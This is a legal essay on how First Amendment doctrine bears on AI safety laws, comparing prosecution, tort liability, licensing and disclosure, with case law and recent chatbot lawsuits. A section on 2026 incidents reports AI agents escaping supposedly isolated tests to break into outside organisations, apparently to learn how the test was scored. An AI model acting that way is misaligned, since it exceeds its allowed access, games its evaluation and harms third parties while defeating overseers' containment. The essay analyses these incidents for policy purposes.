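Someone who wants to build a biological weapon won't install a filter to restrict himself, and he may find a DNA supplier that doesn't check his order, but the state can still arrest him. A developer will argue that the state should do that instead of regulating the model, because the Supreme Court has long preferred punishing wrongdoers to silencing speakers.

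### Leaflets and litter

By 1939, Los Angeles, Milwaukee and Worcester, Massachusetts, had banned handing out leaflets in the street because they ended up as litter. In Milwaukee, a picket outside a meat market gave passers-by handbills about a labour dispute, and some passers-by threw them in the street. The police arrested the picket and none of the litterers, as their policy required. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this conviction and those from the other two cities in *Schneider v. State* (1939). Justice Owen Roberts wrote for the Court that there were obvious ways to prevent littering, such as punishing the people who litter.

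A fourth ordinance, from Irvington, New Jersey, required door-to-door canvassers to get a police permit. Applicants had to give their fingerprints, and the police chief could refuse a permit if he doubted their character or suspected fraud. Roberts wrote that the town could punish fraud and trespass as crimes, and that it could not restrict speech even if those methods were "less efficient and convenient" than screening canvassers in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this reasoning in *Talley v. California* (1960), when it struck down a Los Angeles ban on anonymous handbills.

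Read literally, Schneider sets a stricter test for the government than Ashcroft, because the town would lose even if it proved that prosecution worked less well. But the stakes were low, since a city can tolerate some unpunished littering. Roberts said that clean streets were not a good enough reason to stop people handing out literature. He also told courts to weigh how substantial the government's reasons were, and preventing a nerve agent attack is a far more substantial reason than keeping streets clean.

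### An intercepted phone call

In 1993, during pay talks at a Pennsylvania high school, the teachers' union's chief negotiator, Gloria Bartnicki, called the union's president from her car. Someone intercepted and recorded the call, in which the president talked about going to school board members' homes to "blow off their front porches". Jack Yocum, who led a taxpayers' group opposed to the union, found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who played it on air. Federal law forbade people to disclose a call they had reason to know was intercepted illegally, so the two union officials sued Yocum, Vopper and other media defendants.

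In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001, reproduced on FindLaw), the government defended a ban on disclosing illegally intercepted calls and lost six to three. It had argued that eavesdroppers would have less reason to record calls if nobody could publish them. Justice Stevens replied that the "normal method of deterring unlawful conduct" is to punish the person who engages in it, and that Congress could raise the penalties if they were too low. He also found no evidence that the ban reduced eavesdropping. The eavesdropper was wholly unknown in only five of the 206 cases the parties had listed under the wiretapping statute.

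Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, called this "voodoo statistics". People rarely sue an eavesdropper they can't identify, so most eavesdroppers in a list of lawsuits will be known. Of the 61 cases about disclosure or use with published facts, he counted nine with an unknown or unproved eavesdropper, or 15% rather than 2%. He thought Congress could reasonably try to "dry up the market" for intercepted calls, as the law does for stolen goods by punishing those who receive them. Without the ban, an eavesdropper could pass on a tape anonymously and have it published without risk.

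Rehnquist's sample was better because the victim in a disclosure case can sue the person who published the call even if the eavesdropper is unknown. But even in his sample, most of the eavesdroppers were known. The dispute matters for AI because a state could repeat the majority's mistake by counting only the offenders whom prosecutors found.

In Bartnicki, Stevens accepted that the wiretapping law was content-neutral but still asked for a "need of the highest order" before the government could add a restriction on speech to the ordinary criminal law. Rehnquist complained that this was effectively strict scrutiny. Stevens's approach helps developers because a state might have to show why prosecution isn't enough even if it persuades a court to treat its AI law as content-neutral.

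The case is also weaker as precedent than it looks. Two of the six votes came from Justices Breyer and O'Connor, who joined because the broadcasters had acted lawfully until they aired the tape and because the call included a threat of violence. A recipe for a nerve agent is not a matter of public concern in the way that call was. Breyer also wanted to leave legislatures room to respond to new technology.

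The wiretapping law was also meant to work differently from an AI safety mandate, by removing the eavesdropper's incentive. Stevens doubted that many eavesdroppers would notice. A mandate that keeps dangerous help from attackers can work even if they don't fear punishment, because it takes away their means.

### The exception in Ferber

Stevens acknowledged that the government may occasionally restrict one person's speech to deter another person's crime. His main example was the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Ferber* (1982). Paul Ferber, who ran a bookshop, had sold films of young boys engaged in sexual acts. The Court let New York punish him even though he hadn't made the films and the state could have limited its prosecutions to the people who had.

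The people who make child pornography work in secret, while sellers have to reach customers and so are easier to find. The sales also pay for the abuse. In *New York v. Ferber*, reprinted in the textbook chapter *Unprotected Categories*, the Court concluded that the state had to close the distribution network to control production effectively. Circulating the films also harmed the children further. The Court later extended this reasoning to private possession in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), according to the *New York v. Ferber* entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment.

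A state defending an AI law would argue that people who misuse AI are hidden too, while a frontier developer is easy to find. But the Court in Ferber also relied on the fact that selling the films gave producers a financial motive to abuse children, whereas releasing a model doesn't pay anyone to attack a city. The Court also considered the value of the films "exceedingly modest, if not de minimis", which may be true of working instructions for a nerve agent but not of a model that also writes software and explains tax forms.

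Ferber therefore gives more support to a rule against specific dangerous outputs than to a rule against releasing a whole model. Even to defend a rule against outputs, a state shouldn't rely on Ferber too heavily, because the Court refused to extend it to videos of animal cruelty in United States v. Stevens (2010), stressing how closely the market for child pornography was tied to the abuse itself.

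### Crimes already on the books

Federal law already covers most of the ways in which a person might use a model to cause a catastrophe.

| Federal statute | What it punishes | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 175 | Developing, making, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon | Knowledge |
| Chemical weapons, 18 U.S.C. § 229 | Developing, making, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone else to do so | Knowledge |
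| Teaching weapons-making, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) | Teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do it | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that a particular recipient plans to |
| Computer fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1030 | Entering a computer without authorization to take information, or damaging one | Usually intent |

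The biological, chemical and computer statutes also cover attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an attack. Someone who has asked a model how to grow a pathogen, ordered equipment and started work may already have committed a crime that carries a life sentence. This helps developers' case, because prosecution can prevent harm as well as punish it. But the police have to find out about the plan first, and better models may leave them less time to do so.

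The teaching statute is especially useful to a developer's lawyers. Congress considered the danger of weapons instructions and chose to punish only people who share them with a criminal purpose or with knowledge of the recipient's plans. They could argue that a state should observe the same limit, which spares chemistry teachers and textbook publishers.

The state can reply that Congress had human teachers in mind. When a model explains how to make a weapon, the user is the student, and the developer normally doesn't know about the conversation, let alone want an attack. Prosecutors then can't charge anyone under the statute for the teaching. They can charge the user under the other laws, but only once he has done more than ask questions.

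### What happened to recent offenders

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The models did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, so prosecutors could in principle charge those people with computer fraud.

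The attackers broke into a few of the targets. Over ten days, Anthropic banned their accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It reported no arrests.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared intelligence, but the group had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. The report also describes a consultant who seems to have worked for Mali's state intelligence service and built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him too, but the ban did not disable the system because it ran on local AI models. Mali is unlikely to prosecute him for building a system that its own intelligence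 service apparently wanted.

Prosecutions for ordinary fraud have turned out differently. Law360's *Man Pleads Guilty In $10M AI Music Service Theft Scheme Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a man pleaded guilty in a case about bots that streamed thousands of AI-generated songs, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million. He was within reach of an American court, and the government could recover much of the money.

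Anthropic is describing its own safeguards and making its own attributions, so a state would want the underlying evidence before relying on these cases in court. Still, such reports could supply a count of offenders that doesn't depend on anyone suing or charging them, which the Court lacked in Bartnicki. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If a state could find out how many of the people behind such accounts were ever charged, it would have much better evidence on prosecution than a list of court cases. It would also need to separate serious attackers from people who had merely broken a company's rules, and the count would still leave out attackers who used open-weights models on their own machines.

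### Whom prosecution deters

Suppose a hacker faces a 2% chance of conviction and a 20-year sentence. His expected prison time is about five months. Doubling the sentence, as Stevens's advice to Congress would suggest, raises this to about ten months. Raising the chance of conviction to 20% instead makes it four years. These figures are invented, but they show why tougher sentences do little to deter offenders the police rarely catch.

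Living abroad doesn't necessarily protect an offender from prosecution. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* reports that Connor Moucka, a Canadian who hacked more than 165 organisations, pleaded guilty in a US case. The authorities arrested him six months after the breaches began. The Justice Department (2026) also announced that a Nigerian hacker received eight years after Britain extradited him. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a court in Indianapolis sentenced a Russian to 81 months for selling ransomware gangs access to company networks. None of these cases has a known connection to AI, but they show that a state can't dismiss prosecution as hopeless just because an offender lives abroad.

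The argument that prosecution is inadequate is stronger for people who work for a foreign government. That government can refuse to hand them over and may reward them for the crime. An indictment might keep them from travelling, but Congress can do little to deter them by lengthening a sentence they will never serve.

It is harder to judge how AI affects the prosecution of anonymous offenders, because it might help either them or the police. Investigators used to infer something about an attacker from the skill of the attack. Anthropic says this is no longer reliable, because individuals can now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. But one of the criminals it studied exposed his own servers and passwords. Developers also keep records of what customers ask their hosted models to do, which may help the police, though an attacker who runs an open-weights model on his own computer leaves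 no such record with the developer.

A person who expects to die in an attack has no reason to fear prison. Criminal law can stop him only if the police arrest him beforehand, so early detection matters far more than the length of the sentence. Little is documented about recent attempts, but an Associated Press story carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic has blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

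Prison may still deter offenders who can't pay, but no court can make them compensate their victims. The Russian's crimes caused more than $9 million in confirmed losses. Few individuals could repay that much, yet it is less than 1% of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53. The music fraudster's forfeiture comes much closer to undoing the harm than a conviction could after a mass poisoning, because the deaths would be irreversible.

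A developer could answer that no law deters everyone, and that under Ashcroft a court should compare the safety law with better enforcement, such as more investigators, faster reporting from AI companies and closer cooperation with foreign police. A state cannot do all of this itself, since only the federal government can negotiate an extradition treaty.

The state's own law has gaps too. A foreign intelligence agency that loses access to one American model might switch to a foreign or open-weights model, just as the system in Mali ran on local models. The state's best evidence would be that frontier models give attackers help they can't get elsewhere, and that safeguards stop some people whom prosecutors would never reach. Without such evidence, the state has shown only that criminal law is imperfect, and showing that filters were imperfect was not enough for the government to win in Ashcroft.

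### When nobody misused the model

The discussion so far assumes that somebody used a model to commit a crime. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions by their own AI agents that involved no malicious customer. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

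METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

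These incidents undercut the developer's argument for prosecution. Under Schneider, a city should punish the person who drops the leaflet, but here nobody outside the company misused the AI. The computer fraud statute generally requires someone to intend the unauthorized entry, and the employees who started the test may not have intended the agents to enter anyone else's network. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and a court can't imprison it. Salib warned in 2024 that highly capable agents could cause catastrophic harm without any human intentionally directing them to, and prosecuting misusers doesn't address that kind of harm at all.

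The speech claim is also weaker, because entering a company's network is conduct, whatever text the agent produces along the way. Justice Stevens noted in Bartnicki that the First Amendment does not permit anyone to break valid criminal laws to obtain information. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents during tests would restrict very little expression.

The incidents happened during the companies' own tests, so they are better evidence for requiring companies to isolate agents, monitor them and report escapes than for banning the public release of models. They also involved unauthorized access rather than mass death, so a state that wanted to restrict what customers can ask a model about chemistry would need other evidence.

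A developer can still reply that existing law covers companies that behave badly. If managers knew that their AI agents were breaking into other people's computers and let them continue, prosecutors could argue that the managers intended the intrusions. After the disclosures of 2026, a laboratory that ran similar tests without better precautions would find it harder to plead ignorance. If people died, manslaughter laws in many states could apply to gross or criminal negligence.

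This reply works best against a reckless company. It is less convincing against a company that took some precautions but not enough, because a prosecutor would have to prove what a careful laboratory would have done, and the industry has had little time to settle that. Victims could sue for negligence instead, but they would have to rely mainly on state law, because the computer fraud statute lets some victims of computer crime claim damages but expressly excludes claims for negligent software design.

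## Liability after harm and approval before release

If a law required a licence to release a frontier model, a developer could propose that the state instead let it release the model and make it pay for any harm. First Amendment doctrine seems to favour this, because courts distrust prior restraints, which are rules that forbid speech in advance or until an official approves it. In Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart (1976), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the threat of criminal or civil penalties chills speech, while a prior restraint freezes it, at least for a time.

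### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop publication. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three in New York Times Co. v. United States. Its short unsigned opinion said only that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it. The test lawyers usually quote comes from a concurrence by Justice Potter Stewart, who could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

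Justice Byron White joined Stewart but added that he could uphold criminal convictions for publishing even where the facts would not justify an injunction. In his view, the government may sometimes punish a publication that it could not lawfully have blocked.

The government did better in United States v. Progressive (1979), where Judge Robert Warren blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it using public sources and interviews. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country build the bomb sooner. He judged that the risk of many deaths if he wrongly allowed publication outweighed the magazine's loss of an important right if he wrongly stopped it.

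*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that another newspaper then published a letter on the same subject and the government dropped the case. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so a state could cite the case only as one trial judge's view. The way the case ended also raises a problem for a regulator, because withholding a licence from one developer achieves little once another has published comparable weights.

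### Whether a model licence is a prior restraint

A licensing scheme applies to everyone in advance, so the government doesn't have to identify a dangerous publication first. The leading case is Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland agreed that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to sue and might wait a long time for a ruling. Under Freedman, a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule quickly.

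Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organisations, distinguish licensing AI models from classifying AI research. Classification would stop researchers from telling each other what they had learned, which Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. They would apply Stewart's test, and they doubt that the government could meet it without hard evidence. In *Progressive*, the government could point to the known effects of nuclear weapons, but Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI when they wrote in September 2025.

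They call a model licence an administrative prior restraint, which can be constitutional if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government must justify any refusal. They think the state can do without the procedural safeguards if a court considers the licence content-neutral. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court excused a city's park permits from the procedures required by Freedman v. Maryland (1965) on that ground, but it still required standards to guide officials.

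The distinction is persuasive for research papers, which people write for other people to read. But a developer who cannot get a licence is barred from publishing its weights, just as a magazine under an injunction is barred from publishing an article. The safeguards also conflict with the kind of licensing that Mark and Scher describe, in which companies must demonstrate safety before release, as drug makers do. If the regulator's tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, the developer has to wait under a drug-style rule but may go ahead under Freedman. Such uncertainty is likely to be common with frontier models, so the burden of proof could decide many cases.

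A legislature could compromise by requiring developers to submit test results and then giving the regulator 30 days to approve the model or sue. The court would still have a harder job than in Freedman, since a judge can watch a film in two hours but can't inspect everything a model might write. The state might also cite FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990), in which three justices would have let a city refuse business licences without going to court first. They reasoned partly that the applicants had enough at stake to sue over a refusal, and a frontier developer has at least as strong an incentive to do so.

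Whether the licence is content-neutral depends on the tests. Mark and Scher say that safety tests mostly look for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or scheming, but they concede that tests for biological weapons will probably involve judging text, and that training a model to pass could change its answers on unrelated subjects. They therefore advise legislatures to prepare for strict scrutiny. Salib, by contrast, holds that outputs are not protected speech, which would remove much of this problem.

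### How liability deters

Liability deters because a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them. If a flaw has a 10% chance of causing $50 million in damage, expected damages are $5 million, and a company that has to pay them will buy a $2 million fix without a regulator having to find the flaw. The economist Steven Shavell made this case in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), noting that companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do. He thought regulation had the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

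Shavell developed the point about payment in The Judgment Proof Problem (1986). Suppose an AI accident would cause $100 billion in harm, the developer has assets of $10 billion, and the chance of the accident is 2% a year. A precaution costing $500 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth buying because it reduces the expected harm by $1 billion a year (1% of $100 billion). But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by just $100 million a year, and a rational developer skips it.

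These figures are for strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes the whole 2% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected saving of $200 million a year. That saving is larger than under strict liability, but still too small to make the developer spend $500 million.

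The argument that liability is inadequate because developers couldn't pay for the harm is strong for an engineered pandemic but weak for many cyberattacks. A company with $10 billion could pay for some incidents that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. A state that relies on this argument should therefore say in its findings that it is worried about harms no developer could pay for.

Victims must also prove what caused their loss. If an attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, victims may never learn which model he used, so even a developer that could pay damages has less reason to take care.

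### Punitive damages and insurance

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages to try to fix the weaknesses of liability. Courts would award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for some of the risk it took while it still has the money.

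Suppose that for every $100 billion catastrophe, the same kind of failure causes 100 smaller accidents, each doing $10 million in damage. The developer would be unable to pay $90 billion of the catastrophe's cost. Spreading that amount across the smaller accidents adds $900 million in punitive damages to each. The precaution reduces the expected number of smaller accidents from two a year to one. This saves the developer $910 million in compensatory and punitive damages, which is enough to justify spending $500 million on the precaution.

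But $900 million is 90 times the harm the victim suffered. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits. The Court had upheld a much higher ratio in TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp. (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in Philip Morris USA v. Williams (2007), it said that courts may consider only potential harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring strangers to the lawsuit, as most victims of the catastrophe Weil describes would be.

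Many states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would need a change in the law. Juries would have to estimate how close a small accident came to a disaster, and a catastrophe might happen without a smaller accident first.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. If the developer in the example had to buy $50 billion of coverage, an insurer that knew the risks would charge $500 million a year less once the developer took the precaution. The table compares the annual saving with the $500 million cost, under strict liability in every row except the one for negligence.

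| Rule | Developer's annual saving from the precaution | Would it pay $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay the full $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Liability stops at $10 billion in assets | $100 million | No |
| Negligence, with the same assets | $200 million | No |
| Punitive damages of $900 million per small accident | $1.01 billion | Yes |
| Punitive damages limited to nine times the harm | $200 million | No |
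| Compulsory $50 billion insurance, accurately priced | $600 million | Yes |

The insurance option in the table works only if insurers can tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk without past catastrophes to study. Developers may also be unable to buy enough coverage. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each reactor operator buys private insurance, all operators share the cost of an accident that exceeds this coverage, and the law caps their total liability.

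Compulsory insurance can also have the same effect as a licensing requirement. If a developer may not release a model without a policy, and insurers refuse to write one, the model stays off the market as if a regulator had banned it. Unlike a censor under Freedman, the insurer would not have to give reasons or defend its refusal in court.

Under Ashcroft, a challenger could propose Weil's scheme as a less restrictive alternative to licensing, even though no state has tried it. The state couldn't object that only Congress can act, because states can require insurance too. But an alternative has to be available, and the state could fairly argue that punitive damages larger than the Constitution allows are not.

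### Whether damages restrict speech less

In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), an Alabama jury awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. Alabama's courts held that the First Amendment did not apply to a private lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because a state court that awards damages for speech is using the state's power. Justice William Brennan noted that the award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law. Officials could still sue for libel, but the Court required them to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

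*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an essay from the free-speech organisation FIRE, applies this to chatbots. Unlike a newspaper, which can check every sentence before printing it, a developer cannot check everything its model might output. FIRE therefore expects developers who fear lawsuits to block whole subjects, including useful ones such as identifying a cavity or choosing cleaning chemicals.

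FIRE relies on Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), brought by two people who needed liver transplants after eating a poisonous mushroom that an encyclopedia had described as safe. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the publisher, reasoning that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot explaining mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, but an AI agent that operates laboratory equipment is closer to the chart. Developers can also test a model and correct it after release, which a publisher cannot do with a printed book.

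Still, FIRE's worry about uncertainty is reasonable. If a statute forbids models to explain how to make four named pathogens more contagious, a developer can block that help and answer other biology questions. But a cautious developer may block most of microbiology if a jury will decide years later whether an answer was reasonable. The legislature could reduce the uncertainty by protecting developers from liability if they follow specified precautions, but it would then be writing much of the regulation that liability was supposed to replace.

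| | Licence before release | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Delays every covered model, including harmless ones | Penalises proven harm, but the fear of suits affects other answers too |
| Certainty | High if the test is specific, low if officials judge "unreasonable risk" | Low until courts have decided many cases |
| Timing | Speech waits for approval | Speech begins at once, and judgment may take years |
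| Reversibility | A court can overturn a refusal, but users lose the time in between | A court can overturn an award, but may never learn what developers withheld out of fear |

A specific test can also go out of date. Mark and Scher estimate that White House reviews and public comment could take up to eight months for an ordinary federal rule and up to a year for a complex one, not counting drafting time.

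Liability probably restricts speech less than a broad licensing requirement, since the developer can release its model and decide for itself how much risk to take. It is much harder to argue that liability is less restrictive than an audit requirement, because an audit has a predictable fee and need not change anything the model says. Illinois could therefore answer that liability is not less restrictive than its audit duty, if it had evidence of how developers respond to the fear of lawsuits.

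### Speech defences in chatbot suits

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment limits this kind of liability for AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Character.AI suicide case, the company compared its chatbots to other media protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway responded that the company had to explain how the chatbots were similar to those media, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that their output was speech, Courthouse News reported.

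A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains. Character Technologies and Google then agreed to settle the *Garcia* case, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026. The Straits Times' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen's suicide linked to chatbot* reports that they also settled related suits from Colorado, New York and Texas.

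Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that Garcia's claim should have faced strict scrutiny. Her lawyers blamed faulty design, such as missing protections for children, but Lyons thinks the harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. He compares the case to Snyder v. Phelps (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment barred an emotional distress claim against people who picketed a military funeral. If he is right, a state can't assume damages are a milder substitute for regulation, because a claim over a chatbot's words would itself have to be the least restrictive means of preventing the harm.

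A California judge distinguished design from content differently in a social media case. A jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. On June 9, 2026, the judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

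The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot. A limit on session length is a design feature, but a tendency to agree with a delusional user appears only in what the chatbot writes. This problem arises in a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The estate says that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge let the suit continue alongside one brought for his mother's estate, but the ruling concerned parallel lawsuits, not speech (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

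The suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are a closer guide to liability for weapons advice. A widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI answers that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). By November 25, 2026, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

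The plaintiffs could cite Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit allowed victims' families to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers, a concession OpenAI would be very unlikely to make.

Other plaintiffs blame OpenAI for not telling the police when it closed an account for violent content in June 2025. The company linked the account to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The plaintiffs include the province and a school district. OpenAI says her conversations did not meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). On December 3, 2026, a federal judge ordered most of the conversations into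 the public record but let OpenAI withhold operational instructions for making weapons. A duty to warn the police would restrict the model's answers less than a duty to refuse, though it would discourage some users from speaking freely.

Courts can also act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman who feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence asked a judge to keep him off it, and the judge kept his account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Such an order affects one user, whereas a licensing requirement can keep a model from everyone. But a potential victim has to know about the danger to seek an order, and the future victims of a pandemic wouldn't know about it.

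More rulings are likely. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge that about two dozen suits over ChatGPT and self-harm could grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Most of these suits concern harm to users, so a clear ruling might not settle what a developer owes to people who don't use its product.

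### Statutes that change developers' liability

Section 230 will probably help AI developers less than it helps platforms, because a chatbot writes its own answers. Mondaq expects plaintiffs to focus on product design and on what companies say about safety.

California has made it easier to sue over some harms involving AI. Assembly Bill 316, which Newsom signed in 2025, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would matter if an AI agent broke into a company's network without instructions, though the company would still have to prove causation and the other parts of its claim. Senate Bill 243, from the same year, lets people injured by violations of its rules on companion chatbots sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

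Victims can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but a victim who sues under ordinary tort law could use a developer's published framework to show what the company knew about a risk and which precautions it considered reasonable. The state could argue that requiring developers to publish these frameworks makes liability more effective, and that a developer who proposes liability as the alternative is relying on evidence that the requirement helps to produce.

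## Disclosure duties

Besides liability, a developer who objects to a licence or an audit can propose disclosure as an alternative. The state could let the company release its model but require it to publish what it knows about the risks. The Supreme Court has often treated disclosure as milder than a ban. But a disclosure law also compels speech, and xAI is challenging one in California. A state that relies on disclosure may therefore have to show that an even milder measure would not work.

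### Disclosure instead of a ban

In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on corporations' independent spending on election messages but upheld a rule requiring such advertisements to name who paid for them. Justice Kennedy described disclosure as "a less restrictive alternative to more comprehensive regulations of speech" because it does not prevent anyone from speaking.

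The Court had reasoned in a similar way about advertising. In Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission (1980), it considered a New York rule that forbade electric utilities to promote the use of electricity. The state wanted to save energy. The Court set out four questions for judging a restriction on commercial speech, which mainly means advertising:

1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, without misleading anyone? If not, the state may ban it.
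2. Does the state have a substantial interest?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction more extensive than necessary?

New York lost on the fourth question because its ban covered advertisements for efficient devices such as heat pumps, and the state had not shown that a narrower rule would fail. The Court suggested that the state could require utilities to include facts about efficiency and cost in their advertisements. Board of Trustees v. Fox (1989) later relaxed that requirement, so a law needs a reasonable fit with its goal but need not be the least restrictive means.

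Five years after Central Hudson, the Court set a lower standard for some compelled disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He told them that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might owe court costs. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Court let Ohio discipline him for this omission, but not for including a drawing of the device.

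Under *Zauderer*, a court first asks whether the law compels commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". If it does, the court upholds the law as long as it is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

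The Court in Zauderer also refused to compare Ohio's rule with less restrictive alternatives. It considered an advertiser's interest in withholding facts minimal, so it would not strike down a disclosure rule merely because someone could imagine another way to reach the goal. The choice of test matters so much largely because a developer gains little by proposing alternatives if Zauderer applies to a law like SB 53.

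| Test | Disclosures it covers | Importance of milder alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | Factual and uncontroversial commercial speech | Little, unless the duty is unduly burdensome |
| Central Hudson | Other commercial speech | Some, as evidence that the law fits its goal badly |
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech | Often decisive, because the state must prove they would work less well |

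### When the state could publish the facts itself

In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), the Supreme Court reviewed a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of the past year's collections they had passed on to charities. The Court treated this statement as part of a fully protected appeal for a cause, not as commercial speech, so the state needed a narrowly tailored law. The Court named two milder options. North Carolina could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, and it could enforce its fraud laws vigorously.

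Publishing the forms would inform the public without making fundraisers recite an unwelcome figure in the middle of an appeal, but the fundraisers would still have to file them. Riley therefore supports replacing a public statement with a report to an agency, and offers less support to a company that wants to report nothing.

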